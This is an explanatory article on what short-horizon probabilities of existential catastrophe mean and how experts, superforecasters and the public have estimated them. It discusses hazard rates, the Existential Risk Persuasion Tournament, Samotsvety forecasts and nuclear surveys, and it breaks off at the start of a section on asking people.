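# Estimating the probability of existential catastrophe within ten or twenty years, and what such estimates are worth

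## What does a probability of existential catastrophe within ten or twenty years mean?

An existential catastrophe is the extinction of humanity, or the permanent destruction of most of its potential for a good future. Researchers discuss possible causes such as nuclear war, engineered pandemics, asteroid impacts, extreme climate change and the loss of human control over artificial intelligence (AI). No such catastrophe has ever happened, but philosophers, scientists and professional forecasters have estimated the probability of one. Some estimates cover a century, some cover a decade or two, and many don't specify a time period.

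The best-known single estimate is from the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord, who wrote in *The Precipice* (2020) that humanity faces a 1 in 6 chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years. The Forecasting Research Institute collected a more systematic set of estimates in 2022 through its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament (XPT). *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) describes the tournament. Its participants were domain experts, who specialize in a hazard such as AI or nuclear weapons, and superforecasters, who have a record of unusually accurate forecasts on questions that mostly resolve within a year or so. They gave probabilities for 2030, 2050 and 2100.

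### Extinction, existential catastrophe and global catastrophe

Human extinction is the end of the species, though the XPT's organisers also counted a fall in world population below 5,000, which would leave fewer than about one person in 1.6 million alive. A global catastrophe is a disaster that kills a large part of humanity without ending it. The XPT's organisers set the threshold at the death of more than 10% of all people within five years, at present some 800 million. *Extinction of the human species* (ÓhÉigeartaigh, 2025), a review of the field, mentions another threshold of 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of damage. The influenza of 1918 killed at least 17 million people but at most about 5% of humanity, so it meets the second threshold but not the XPT's.

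Existential catastrophe overlaps with both extinction and global catastrophe. It includes extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and a permanent tyranny, even if nobody dies early under it. A consistent person therefore cannot give existential catastrophe a lower probability than extinction. Its probability could be higher or lower than that of global catastrophe, because a permanent tyranny could arise without mass deaths, and humanity could lose a tenth of its members and recover within a few generations.

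Estimates for these outcomes can differ widely. Hadshar, who wrote up the XPT's results on AI with the institute, lists the superforecasters' medians (the middle answers of the group). For a global catastrophe from any cause by 2030, the median was 0.85%, which is 85 times the 0.01% for extinction. For AI as the cause, the medians were 0.01% and 0.0001%, a ratio of 100. One person can consistently hold both estimates, because killing the last few thousand people is much harder than killing the first billion. Astral Codex Ten's *The Extinction Tournament* points out that people in bunkers and on remote islands would survive the blasts of a nuclear war and probably any nuclear winter that followed. Xia and colleagues (2022), cited by ÓhÉigeartaigh, estimate that a war between Russia and the United States could kill over 5 billion people, mostly through famine, though other modellers expect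 much less soot and hunger. Even 5 billion deaths, about six times the 10% threshold, would leave around 3 billion people alive.

The number of survivors below which humanity would probably die out is a matter of judgement. The essay *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction* gives a best guess that extinction becomes more likely than not once somewhere between 80,000 and 8,000 people are left. If that is roughly right, a disaster that killed anywhere from a tenth of humanity to 99.999% of it would be a global catastrophe but probably would not lead to extinction. Where existential catastrophe begins within that range depends on how likely a person thinks recovery is and how much weight they give to bad futures in which most people live.

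The ranking of causes can depend on whether the outcome is global catastrophe or extinction. After the tournament, XPT superforecasters gave natural pathogens a 1% chance of causing a global catastrophe by 2100 and engineered pathogens a 0.8% chance. For extinction, they gave natural pathogens a 0.0018% chance and engineered pathogens a 0.01% chance.

People who repeat such estimates often replace existential catastrophe with a different outcome, such as extinction. Axios' *What existential risk can teach us about the coronavirus pandemic* (2020) correctly reported Ord's 1 in 6 as the chance of an existential catastrophe, but the headline of *Is there really a 1 in 6 chance of human extinction* (2023) presented it as the chance of extinction. 80,000 Hours' interview page, *Toby Ord on the precipice and humanity’s potential futures*, refers to humanity "being extinguished", and The Generalist's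 *Existential risk and the future of humanity* refers to a "civilization-ending catastrophe". The headline could mislead a reader who compares Ord's 1 in 6, or about 17%, with the XPT superforecasters' 1% for extinction by 2100. Ord and the superforecasters do disagree, but the seventeenfold ratio doesn't measure by how much, because Ord's estimate covers a broader outcome and a period twenty years longer.

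### The vocabulary of probability

A subjective probability is a number from 0 to 1 that measures how strongly a person expects an event, with or without data on how often such events happen. For example, a woman might give a 70% chance that her brother will come to her wedding, though she has no past weddings of her own to count. Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020), in *An Analysis and Evaluation of Methods Currently Used to Quantify the Likelihood of Existential Hazards*, contrast this with the frequentist notion, which bases a probability on how often something happened in past observations. They find that the subjective notion dominates the study of existential risk. Anyone who states a subjective probability must still give reasons that others can challenge, and must revise it when new evidence comes in.

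Some of the reasons may still come from counting past cases. To price a policy for a 19-year-old driver, an insurer looks at other 19-year-old drivers in the same region. These drivers are the reference class, the set of past cases the insurer treats as similar. The share of them who had an accident last year is the base rate.

Odds express a probability as the chance that an event happens divided by the chance that it does not. A probability of 1 in 6, such as the chance of throwing a six with one die, is the same as odds of 1 to 5. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten. It is often the natural unit for comparing very small probabilities, since 0.01% and 1% look close together on a scale from 0 to 100 but differ by a factor of 100, or two orders of magnitude.

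Calibration and scoring rules are two ways to judge forecasts once the outcomes are known. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. If a weather forecaster is well calibrated, it rains on about one in ten of the days they give a 10% chance of rain. A scoring rule is a formula that rates each forecast against its outcome. The most common one, the Brier score, squares the difference between the forecast probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. A forecaster who gives an 80% chance of rain therefore scores 0.04 if it rains and 0.64 if it stays dry, and lower scores are better. Whether anyone can apply either method to an event as rare as existential catastrophe is a separate problem.

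The last term is the hazard rate, the chance that an event happens in a given year if it has not happened before. For a car that has run for ten years, it is the chance that the engine fails for good in the eleventh. The hazard rate can rise every year, as it does for an old car, or stay constant, as the chance of throwing a six does from one throw to the next.

### From a century to a decade

The hazard rate is what connects forecasts over different horizons, a horizon being the period that a forecast covers. Suppose that the yearly hazard is a constant $h$. To survive $t$ years humanity must survive each of them in turn, and the chance of that is $(1-h)^t$. If $P$ is the probability of catastrophe over a long period of $T$ years, the probability over a shorter period of $t$ years is then

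$$p(t) = 1 - (1-P)^{t/T}.$$

With Ord's $P = 1/6$ and $T = 100$, this gives $1-(5/6)^{0.1}$, or about 1.8%, for ten years and $1-(5/6)^{0.2}$, or about 3.6%, for twenty. The yearly hazard is about 0.18%, roughly 1 in 550. Dividing 1/6 by ten gives 1.7% for the decade, which is close enough, but for large probabilities division is far off. A 90% chance over a century corresponds to 21% per decade, whereas division gives 9%.

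Ord presented his estimates as right to the order of magnitude and said that each could easily be three times too high or too low. If that also holds for the total, the ten-year figure could be anywhere from 0.6% to 6.7%. The second digit in "1.8%" comes only from the arithmetic.

The more serious weakness is the assumption that the hazard is constant. This is reasonable for natural causes. Asteroid impacts do not become more frequent from one century to the next, and the long survival of the genus *Homo* limits how high the natural risk can be. Snyder-Beattie and colleagues (2019), as reported by ÓhÉigeartaigh, put the yearly chance of extinction from such causes below 1 in 870,000, or below about 1 in 87,000 for a decade. Baum, also cited in the review, objects that modern civilisation may be fragile in ways that early humans were not. But Ord gives natural causes only 1 in 10,000 for the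 century, less than a thousandth of his total. Nearly all of his 1 in 6 comes from things that people do or build, and there is no reason to expect those risks to be spread evenly over a hundred years.

Beard and colleagues, discussing a different set of estimates, note that it matters a great deal whether one assumes the risk is constant over time or rises and falls. Ord's later assessment fits the second assumption better. In *The Precipice revisited*, a lecture given four years after the book, Ord (2024) judged that the risk of nuclear war had risen since Russia's invasion of Ukraine, while some other risks had fallen.

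### When the hazard rises

XPT participants gave separate forecasts for different dates, so their answers show how far the conversion can go wrong. The superforecasters' median probability of extinction from any cause was 0.01% by 2030, 0.3% by 2050 and 1% by 2100. Spreading the 1% evenly over the 78 years from 2022 would give about 0.1% by 2030, ten times their actual median for that date.

The yearly hazard implied by such a series is the probability added between two dates, divided by the chance of surviving to the first date and then by the number of years between them. For 2030 to 2050, the added probability is 0.29% and the chance of surviving to 2030 is almost 1, so dividing by twenty years gives about 0.0145% a year, or 1 in 6,900. The table applies this calculation to four of the series that Hadshar lists, over three periods of eight, twenty and fifty years.

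| Superforecasters' outcome | Yearly hazard, 2022–2030 | 2030–2050 | 2050–2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Global catastrophe, any cause | 1 in 940 | 1 in 650 | 1 in 900 |
| Extinction, any cause | 1 in 80,000 | 1 in 6,900 | 1 in 7,100 |
| Extinction, natural causes outside human activity | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 2 million | 1 in 1.7 million |
| Extinction, AI | 1 in 8 million | 1 in 67,000 | 1 in 14,000 |

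The hazard from natural causes is almost constant, as it should be. The hazard of global catastrophe is nearly constant too, so the constant-hazard formula would have worked fairly well there. It converts the superforecasters' 9.05% by 2100 into just under 1% by 2030, close to the 0.85% they gave. The hazard of extinction rises about twelvefold after 2030 and then stays level. The hazard of extinction through AI rises more than a hundredfold and then almost fivefold again.

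A forecaster whose hazard rises in this way thinks that the danger comes mostly from something that does not exist yet. For example, a hypothetical machine might carry a 1 in 1,000 chance per year of killing everyone once it is built. If the chance that someone has built it is 1% in 2030 and 50% in 2050, the hazard rises from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 2,000 only because the machine is more likely to exist. The XPT's superforecasters seem to have reasoned partly along these lines. In a survey after the tournament, the superforecasters who responded raised their probability of extinction through AI by 2100 from 0.225% to 1% on the assumption that artificial general intelligence (roughly, cheap AI that can fully replace human labour) arrives by 2070.

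The table supports little more than that, because its entries are medians, and the median forecaster for 2030 may not be the median forecaster for 2050. The institute also asked about total extinction separately. By 2050 the medians for AI, nuclear war and natural causes add up to about 0.04%, far short of the 0.3% for total extinction. Pathogens have no figure for that date, but they would have to add about 0.26 percentage points to fill the gap, and their median for the whole period to 2100 is only 0.012%. The figures therefore don't explain the twelvefold jump for total extinction, which may partly reflect the round numbers people choose when a probability is tiny. Ezra Karger, the institute's research director, conceded in an interview with Rodriguez and Harris (2024), *Ezra Karger on what superforecasters and experts think about existential risks*, that nobody yet knows how to elicit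 forecasts of very unlikely events well.

The time left before a fixed date also shrinks. "By 2030" meant eight years when the XPT closed in October 2022, and it means about four in October 2026. If the superforecasters' hazards still held, the chance of extinction would be about 0.09% in the ten years from the end of 2026 and about 0.24% in the twenty years, with almost all of the risk falling after 2030. The ten-year figure would be lower if the hazard rose gradually instead of jumping after 2030.

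### What is special about short horizons

A catastrophe within ten years has to begin soon and come from technology and institutions that mostly exist or are close. That changes the evidence a forecaster can use. ÓhÉigeartaigh estimates that the world has about 12,500 nuclear warheads, and a forecaster can ask who controls them and what might set them off. Astronomers have tracked 95% of the asteroids more than a kilometre wide. Mirror bacteria, by contrast, have not yet been made. They would be synthetic organisms whose molecules have reversed handedness, and they might evade the immune systems of people, animals and plants. In 2024 a group of leading biologists called for a halt to work towards them. Whether someone makes such an organism in five years or in twenty-five matters little for a forecast to 2120, but for a ten-year forecast it matters more than almost anything else about them.

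The short horizon also leaves little time for the event to run its course. Under the XPT's definition, the population has to be below 5,000 by the date in question, so an engineered disease released in the ninth year that did not reduce the population to that level until the fifteenth would not count towards a ten-year estimate. Existential catastrophe is harder to date because its definition includes the word "permanent", and nobody at the end of year ten could confirm that a tyranny or a collapse will last forever. The sensible reading is that the point of no return falls within the ten years, even if the worst consequences come later, but a survey respondent may well assume that those consequences must also occur within the ten years. Someone who expects a loss of control long before the deaths could give quite different numbers under the two readings.

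One clear advantage of short horizons is that the forecaster will probably still be working when they end. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, name slow feedback on accuracy as one of the chief obstacles to forecasting these risks, along with the lack of good early signs of long-run outcomes. A forecast for 2035 comes with expectations about 2028 and 2030 that somebody can check, while a forecast for 2100 gives its author no feedback. According to *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”*, the XPT's organisers plan to compare people's accuracy on questions that resolve in 2024, 2030 and 2050. The first 38 questions had resolved by mid-2025, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*. These questions cover matters such as AI progress and concern existential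 catastrophe only indirectly, so a good record on them is evidence of how well the forecaster understands the first few years of the period.

### Why an undated p(doom) cannot be compared with another

In conversation and in the press, people often give their "p(doom)", meaning their probability that AI will cause an existential catastrophe. Many don't say by what date, and many don't define doom.

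A p(doom) without a date does not determine a hazard rate. Ten per cent within ten years is a yearly hazard of about 1%, and ten per cent within a century is a yearly hazard of about 0.1%. Any constant hazard also makes catastrophe nearly certain over a long enough period. At the 0.18% a year that follows from Ord's figure, the chance of catastrophe within a thousand years is 84%. Someone who gives an undated p(doom) of 10% must therefore either have an unstated date in mind or believe that the danger will eventually fade, for example because humanity learns to control the technology, and the number alone is not enough to tell which.

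Matching estimates can be as misleading as differing ones, because they may be for different outcomes and periods. Among the estimates that Hadshar compares with the XPT's, two are 5%, one by the philosopher Joe Carlsmith and the other from a survey by Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom. Carlsmith's is for existential catastrophe by 2070, and the survey's is for extinction by 2100. Existential catastrophe is the broader outcome, but the survey's estimate covers a longer period, so nobody can tell from the figures alone which implies the greater fear of AI.

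For *Database of existential risk estimates*, MichaelA (2020) tried to collect every published estimate and found that it is often hard to tell what people are estimating. One entry is a remark by Frank Tipler, who told the writer William Poundstone that he now thought humans would be "wiped out this century". MichaelA left the probability blank. Tipler might have meant anything above 50%, or only that people should worry more. It was also not certain that he meant extinction rather than the end of civilisation as we know it.

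The probability also depends on how people will respond to the risk, though forecasters seldom state what they assume about this. A forecast can itself affect the response, since alarming numbers may lead governments to act. Beard and colleagues assume that people will keep working against the risk about as hard as they did when the estimate was made, and they suspect that this assumption usually makes estimates too high. Someone who expects a strong reaction to the first serious accident will give a lower figure than someone who leaves it out, even if the two agree about the technology.

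A later project that Karger described to Rodriguez and Harris shows most clearly how much disagreement between forecasters can depend on the date in the question. It brought together 22 people, one group worried about AI and the other sceptical. The worried group put the probability of extinction through AI by 2100 at 25% and the sceptics put it at 0.1%, a ratio of 250. Asked about the next thousand years, and about a broader set of outcomes that also included the loss of half the population together with a large fall in wellbeing, the worried group gave 40% and the sceptics 30%. Some of this convergence comes from the broader definition. But in a rough calculation that treats the outcomes as the same, the worried group's yearly hazard is about 0.37% until 2100 and about a fifteenth of that afterwards, while the sceptics' hazard rises about thirtyfold. The worried group expects a dangerous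 century, then a safer time for those who survive. The sceptics expect the danger to come later, so a question about the next ten or twenty years covers the period on which the two groups differ most.

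## What numbers have experts, forecasters and the public given?

In the XPT, superforecasters and experts answered the same questions about extinction and global catastrophe, and members of the public answered some of them. The tournament is therefore a good basis for comparing the groups over short horizons, although its figures are now four years old. Later studies cover periods of almost exactly ten or twenty years, but their questions are about much smaller disasters.

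### How the tournament worked

The tournament ran from June to October 2022 and had 169 participants, 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar reverses the two group sizes, which can't be right, because 88 superforecasters answered the questions about extinction. Most of the experts specialised in AI, nuclear weapons or other hazards, and some studied existential risk in general. For each hazard, the organisers reported the specialists' answers separately. These groups were small, with about 30 people for AI and 13 for nuclear weapons.

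Over four stages, participants shared forecasts and arguments with a team, tried to persuade one another and revised their answers. Each team wrote a summary of its main arguments, but every participant kept an individual forecast. The published medians come from the final stage.

The organisers paid bonuses to participants who wrote persuasive explanations and forecast accurately. Forecasts for dates as late as 2100 can't be checked in time to pay bonuses, so for dates after 2030 the organisers rewarded participants for predicting what the other experts and superforecasters would answer. Karger, Monrad and colleagues had proposed this method in *Reciprocal Scoring* (2021) for questions whose answers can't be observed in time.

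Participants in the XPT stopped updating their forecasts on 31 October 2022, a month before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so all of its AI forecasts were made before most people had used a capable language model.

The table gives the medians for the two nearer dates.

| Cause and group | Global catastrophe by 2030 | By 2050 | Extinction by 2030 | By 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Any cause, superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 0.01% | 0.3% |
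| AI, superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 0.0001% | 0.03% |
| AI, AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 0.02% | 1.1% |
| Nuclear weapons, superforecasters | 0.5% | 1.83% | 0.001% | 0.01% |
| Nuclear weapons, nuclear experts | 1% | 3.4% | 0.02% | 0.12% |
| Natural causes outside human activity, superforecasters | 0.0026% | 0.015% | 0.0004% | 0.0014% |

Pathogens are missing because the organisers left them out of the main tournament. Their funders worried that the discussion could spread dangerous information.

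The superforecasters considered extinction by 2030 ten times as likely from nuclear weapons as from AI, but extinction by 2050 three times as likely from AI as from nuclear weapons. The AI experts and the nuclear experts each gave 0.02% for their own hazard by 2030, but the AI experts' figure for 2050 was about nine times the nuclear experts'. Across all fields, the experts' median estimates for 2100 were 6% for extinction from any cause and 20% for a global catastrophe, compared with 1% and 9% for the superforecasters.

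### The gap between the groups at short horizons

The specialists gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters for both hazards, both outcomes and all three dates. The next table shows the ratio of the specialists' median to the superforecasters', which varies with the date.

| Outcome | 2030 | 2050 | 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction through AI | 200 | 37 | 8 |
| Global catastrophe through AI | 35 | 7 | 6 |
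| Extinction through nuclear weapons | 20 | 12 | 7 |
| Global catastrophe through nuclear weapons | 2 | 2 | 2 |

The ratio of the specialists' figure to the superforecasters' is largest at the shortest horizon for three of the four outcomes. The exception is nuclear catastrophe, where the specialists' figure is about double at every date. Nuclear weapons already exist in large numbers, so a forecaster who thinks nuclear war fairly likely will think so for this decade as well as for later ones. However, a forecaster who expects powerful AI to arrive late will give a very low figure for 2030 even if they consider it dangerous.

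The yearly hazards are consistent with this explanation. The AI experts' medians imply a hazard of extinction through AI that rises from about 1 in 40,000 a year up to 2030 to 1 in 1,850 from 2030 to 2050, then falls slightly to 1 in 2,600 from 2050 to 2100. The superforecasters' hazard is much lower throughout but keeps rising, reaching 1 in 14,000 a year after 2050. The experts expected the dangerous period to begin sooner, and the two groups' hazards are closest in the second half of the century.

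The difference between the estimates for nuclear catastrophe and nuclear extinction probably comes from disagreement about nuclear winter. The Forecasting Research Institute suggests that specialists and superforecasters disagreed more about how severe a nuclear winter would be than about how likely a nuclear war is. Some participants thought that even a war between India and Pakistan could cause a catastrophic winter, while others doubted that a global nuclear war would cause one at all.

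The factor of 200 is less reliable than it looks, because it depends on the superforecasters' median of 0.0001%, or one in a million, and few people have practice in telling one in a million from one in a hundred thousand. If the median superforecaster had written 0.001% instead, the ratio would be 20. The ratio shrinks at later dates, but the gap in percentage points grows, from 0.02 for extinction through AI by 2030 to 1.07 by 2050 and 2.6 by 2100. Even a gap of 0.02 points is not negligible when the outcome is the death of everyone. With 8 billion people, the experts' 0.02% comes to 1.6 million expected deaths and the superforecasters' 0.0001% to 8,000.

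Karger and colleagues report that four months of discussion barely narrowed these gaps. The Forecasting Research Institute found that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall on the short-term questions that had resolved by mid-2025.

### The spread within each group

Individual answers differed much more within each group than the medians differed between groups. In the answers the institute published, the highest probability of extinction through AI by 2100 among the 88 superforecasters was about 100 billion times the lowest one above zero.

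Of the 163 participants across all groups who gave a probability of extinction through AI by 2100, seven answered exactly 0, and six of those were superforecasters. The seven probably meant that the chance was negligible, since a literal zero would mean that no evidence could ever change their minds. Without the zeros, about 5% of the answers were below one in a million and about 5% were above 37%. For extinction through nuclear weapons, the corresponding limits were about 1 in 140,000 and 4%. The upper limit was therefore almost 400,000 times the lower one for AI, but under 6,000 times the lower one for nuclear weapons.

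Within groups, too, people often disagreed more about the near future than about the distant one. The AI experts' estimates of the chance of extinction through AI by 2100 were spread fairly evenly between 1 in 1,000 and near certainty, apart from two that were far lower. For 2030, their estimates spanned about ten orders of magnitude. The 15 participants who study existential risk in general were within one or two orders of magnitude of each other for 2100, but they too were deeply divided about 2030.

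These extremes make the disagreement look more important in practice than it is. People who answer one in a billion or one in a trillion differ by a factor of a thousand, yet all of them would ignore the danger. Two people who answer 0.1% and 30% differ by a smaller factor but would probably live and vote differently. Even without the far tail, the spread within each group is much larger than the eightfold gap between the two medians for 2100, so knowing whether someone is an AI expert or a superforecaster does little to predict their answer.

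*Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* reports that participants who gave high estimates of the risk from AI also tended to give high estimates for pathogens and nuclear weapons. Expertise can't easily explain this, since few people are experts in all three. In an interview published by Rodriguez and Harris, Karger raised the possibility that people differ in how fragile they believe the world to be, and that this belief affects all their answers.

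### Ten-year estimates from Samotsvety

In 2024, seven members of the forecasting team Samotsvety estimated how likely various causes were to kill more than a million people in a single year during the following ten years. Not everyone answered every question. The table lists most of the results.

| Cause | Probability within ten years | Range |
|---|---|---|
| War | 23% | 18% to 40% |
| Natural pandemic | 22% | 10% to 30% |
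| Causes not on the list | 21% | 15% to 30% |
| A third world war | 12% | 5% to 40% |
| AI | 10% | 1% to 40% |
| Climate change | 2.5% | 1% to 5% |
| Biological or chemical accident | 2.4% | 0.8% to 10% |
| Biological weapons | 2.2% | 2% to 2.5% |
| Volcanoes | 1% | 0.2% to 2% |
| Civil war in the United States | 0.92% | 0.05% to 3% |
| Asteroid impact | 0.02% | – |

The rows can't be added to get a total, because one event can count in several rows. If an army used an AI-designed biological weapon in a third world war, the deaths would count under AI, biological weapons and world war. The team's notes on the individual items give slightly higher figures for three rows: 25% for war, 15% for a third world war and 2.6% for a biological or chemical accident.

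None of these events is an existential catastrophe. A million deaths is about one person in 8,000, and the XPT's threshold for a global catastrophe is about 800 times higher. Samotsvety's threshold is low enough that the forecasters counted four pandemics of the last hundred years, including Covid-19 and HIV/AIDS, towards their base rate. They chose the events in the table as possible precursors of something worse, but the table does not show how often a disaster of this size would lead to an existential one.

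The 10% for AI averages six answers, using the geometric mean of their odds: 1%, 2%, 10%, 16%, 35% and 40%. The forecaster who answered 40% gave a 40% chance that superintelligent AI would arrive within ten years and a 70% chance that, if it did, AI would kill a million people in a year. The forecaster also counted wars that AI made possible. Someone who excluded such wars would be estimating a less likely event, so part of the range may come from different readings of the question.

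The 21% for causes not on the list comes from four forecasters, whose figures ranged from 15% to 30%, even though the team had tried to list everything that could plausibly go wrong. One of the four remarked that probabilities become unreliable when the right category is missing from one's hypotheses. If the 21% is roughly right, adding up the known dangers will leave out a large part of the risk. This omission matters less for estimates of extinction, since most unforeseen events that could kill a million people could not kill eight billion.

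Samotsvety's 10% for AI is hard to compare with the XPT's figures because the two differ in the number of deaths, the people who answered and the year. Assuming a constant hazard between dates, the XPT superforecasters' medians for a global catastrophe through AI give roughly 0.15% for the ten years from 2025. Between 2022 and 2024 language models improved greatly, and many people raised their expectations of AI. The figures alone can't show how much of the gap comes from that change and how much from Samotsvety's lower threshold for deaths.

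### A twenty-year estimate of nuclear catastrophe

In the largest survey of nuclear specialists, *Can Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace?*, Williams, Karger and colleagues (2024) asked for the probability that nuclear weapons would kill more than 10 million people within a five-year period by 2045, the centenary of the bombings of Hiroshima and Nagasaki. Participants answered in the spring of 2024, about 21 years before the deadline.

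The researchers recruited more broadly than the XPT's organisers had. They wrote to 514 specialists, advertised through professional associations and asked potential participants to suggest two colleagues who would agree with them about nuclear risk and two who would disagree. Experts needed five years of relevant work, or two years and a graduate degree. The first of two surveys was completed by 110 experts and 41 superforecasters. Participants received $250, plus $50 for each hour beyond the fifth, up to a limit. The median participant reported spending nine hours on the two surveys. Most participants were based in the United States or Western Europe. South Asia was also well represented, but very few experts were from East Asia, Eastern Europe or the Middle East.

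| Group | Number of people | Median by 2045 | Middle half of the answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 110 | 5% | 1% to 18.5% |
| Superforecasters | 41 | 1% | 0.15% to 2.3% |
| Public | 401 | 10% | 1% to 35% |

If the hazard is constant, the experts' 5% corresponds to about 2.4% over ten years and the superforecasters' 1% to about 0.5%. A war that killed 10 million people would be one of the worst events in history, but like Samotsvety's events, it would be far from existential, since it would leave more than 99.8% of humanity alive.

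The study also covered events by 2030 that might lead to such a war. The median expert gave a Chinese invasion of Taiwan a 25% chance and the median superforecaster 19%. For fighting between Russia and the United States with more than 500 deaths, the medians were 5% and 1.8%. The experts put a deliberate nuclear detonation, other than a test, at 1%, and the superforecasters at 0.5%. These are six-year forecasts about specific events, so they can be checked in a little over three years. The two groups often agreed more closely on the effect of such events than on their likelihood. The median member of either group would roughly triple their estimate of nuclear catastrophe if Russian and American forces fought.

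The medians of this study are hard to reconcile with those of the XPT. The XPT superforecasters' 1.83% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2050 implies a yearly chance of about 1 in 1,600 that nuclear weapons kill more than 800 million people. The 2024 superforecasters' median implies a yearly chance of about 1 in 2,100 that they kill more than 10 million. Any war that meets the first threshold also meets the second, so no one could consistently hold both views. The two groups had different members, and the XPT began a few months after Russia's invasion of Ukraine, when fear of escalation was fresh. Still, one would expect a threshold eighty times lower to raise the estimate considerably. The experts' figures do rise as the threshold falls, from about 1 in 830 a year for more than 800 million deaths to about 1 in 410 for more than 10 million. A plausible explanation is that many people form an opinion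 about how likely a nuclear war is and pay little attention to the number of deaths in the question.

### What the public answers

Members of the public surveyed for the XPT usually gave higher probabilities than the superforecasters, and often higher ones than the experts. The median among the 478 people surveyed was 4% for a nuclear catastrophe by 2030, 6% by 2050 and 10% by 2100. Their median for extinction through nuclear weapons by 2030 was 1%, a thousand times the superforecasters' figure and fifty times the nuclear experts'.

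These medians are hard to take at face value. The public's median for nuclear extinction was 1% by 2030 and also 1% by 2050, which, taken literally, would mean no added risk between those dates. For extinction through AI, the median rose a thousandfold, from 0.001% by 2030 to 1% by 2050. Many respondents probably wrote 1% to mean "very unlikely" and did not compare it with their other answers. The public's figures also change enormously when a survey asks for odds instead of percentages.

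In other surveys, people choose between verbal answers instead of giving a number. In 2023 the research organisation Rethink Priorities asked members of the public how likely AI was to cause human extinction within ten years and within fifty. For the ten-year period, 66% chose "not at all likely", the lowest option, and 46% chose it for the fifty-year period. When asked in the same survey for the most likely cause of extinction, with no period specified, 42% chose nuclear war and 4% chose AI.

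The percentages in such surveys are shares of respondents, not probabilities of catastrophe. Williams and colleagues cite polls in which the share of American adults who thought a nuclear war within ten years "very likely" or "fairly likely" rose from 34% at the end of February 2022 to 67% two years later. Such a share could rise from 0% to 100% with hardly any change in what people believed, if everyone moved from just below "fairly likely" to just above it. The World Economic Forum's 2025 risk survey had more than 1,300 respondents from business, government, universities and civil society. Over a ten-year horizon, 40% of them expected looming global catastrophic risks from environmental causes, 18% from geopolitical causes and 12% from technology. The survey did not use the XPT's definition of a catastrophe, and its report did not treat human extinction as a risk.

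### Who gives a number

The numbers also depend on who answers. In the XPT, 42% of the experts and 9% of the superforecasters had attended a meeting of the effective altruism movement, which has long treated existential risk as a priority. Commenters on *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* quote these shares from the full report, along with dropout rates of 51% for the experts and 19% for the superforecasters. The experts' closer ties to effective altruism probably raised their medians. The effect of the dropouts is harder to guess. One commenter suspects that the experts who stayed were unusually open to strange ideas, but others may have left because the work took too long. Superforecasters earned their title mostly on questions about politics and economics, which did not test whether they understand AI.

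People who work on these risks have given even higher figures in surveys. The table shows two of these surveys alongside a survey of AI researchers by the group AI Impacts and a forecast by users of Metaculus, a prediction website open to anyone. Hadshar quotes the Metaculus figure.

| Who answered | Outcome | Horizon | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI researchers, AI Impacts survey of 2022 | An extremely bad outcome, such as extinction, if high-level machine intelligence is built | None | 5% |
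| 44 people working on long-term AI risk, 2021 | A drastically worse future because AI systems did not do what people intended | None | 30% |
| 59 people at a summit on existential security | Human extinction | 2100 | 25% |
| Users of Metaculus | Extinction through AI | 2100 | 1.9% |

People who think the danger is negligible are unlikely to make a career of preventing it, so the 25% and the 30% come from groups that already contained few sceptics. This doesn't show that the figures are wrong, and these people have spent more time on the problem than almost anyone else. But their median can't represent the opinion of experts in general, and the results of the two surveys without a time horizon can't be converted into ten-year probabilities.

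People who publish their own estimates are entirely self-selected. Ord gave AI a 10% chance of causing an existential catastrophe by 2120. Hadshar lists an estimate by Fodor for the same date that is 20,000 times lower, at 0.0005%. In 2021, the philosopher David Thorstad gave a 0.00002% chance, or 1 in 5 million, of a catastrophe through AI by 2070. Readers on the forum LessWrong found it hard to believe that anyone could be so confident, but at least a tenth of the XPT's superforecasters gave a lower figure for extinction through AI by 2100.

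Many sceptics give no number. The AI researcher Yann LeCun has declined to name an exact probability, saying only that AI is less likely than an asteroid to cause extinction. Gary Marcus, a critic of current AI methods, called extinction "pretty unlikely", though he thought the chance of an AI-caused disaster on the scale of Covid-19 was fairly high. A collection of published probabilities leaves out such answers, so its average will tend to be higher than the average opinion of people who have thought about the question.

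## How do people arrive at these numbers?

Ord gave a considered judgement, while some of Samotsvety's forecasters counted volcanic eruptions. Beard and colleagues reviewed 66 sources that quantify catastrophic hazards and sorted the methods into ten types. In 45% of the sources, including all those on AI, the number was based at least partly on somebody's opinion, with no direct reference to data, a model or a formal argument. The reviewers also graded each method informally on four criteria, and the table shows the grades for two of them.

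| Method | What the estimator does | Rigour | Ease of use |
|---|---|---|---|
| Philosophical argument | Reasons from general premises, such as humanity's probable place in its own history | Very low | High |
| Extrapolation and toy models | Extends a historical record, or multiplies the chances of a few steps | Low | High |
| Fault tree | Maps how smaller failures combine into the disaster | Medium | Medium |
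| Bayesian network | Does the same for events that influence one another | Medium to high | Low |
| Adapted large model | Uses an existing climate, epidemic or asteroid model for extreme cases | High | Very low |
| Individual opinion | States a considered judgement | Low to medium | High |
| Opinion survey | Takes the average or median of many judgements | Medium | Medium |
| Weighted survey | Gives some people's judgements more weight than others' | Low to medium | Low |
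| Structured elicitation | Trains experts, questions them closely or lets them compare reasons | Medium to high | Low |
| Prediction market | Lets people trade on the outcome | Medium | Medium |

On the Global Catastrophic Risk Institute's website, the risk analyst Seth Baum points out that, according to the grades, the methods that give good results are hard to use and the easy ones give poor results. In their reply to Baum, *Existential Risk Assessment*, Beard, Rowe and Fox (2020) accept this trade-off but argue that researchers could easily improve on both counts. Their original review suggests how, since many estimators don't explain their reasoning or state how uncertain they are, although either would take little extra work.

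### Asking people

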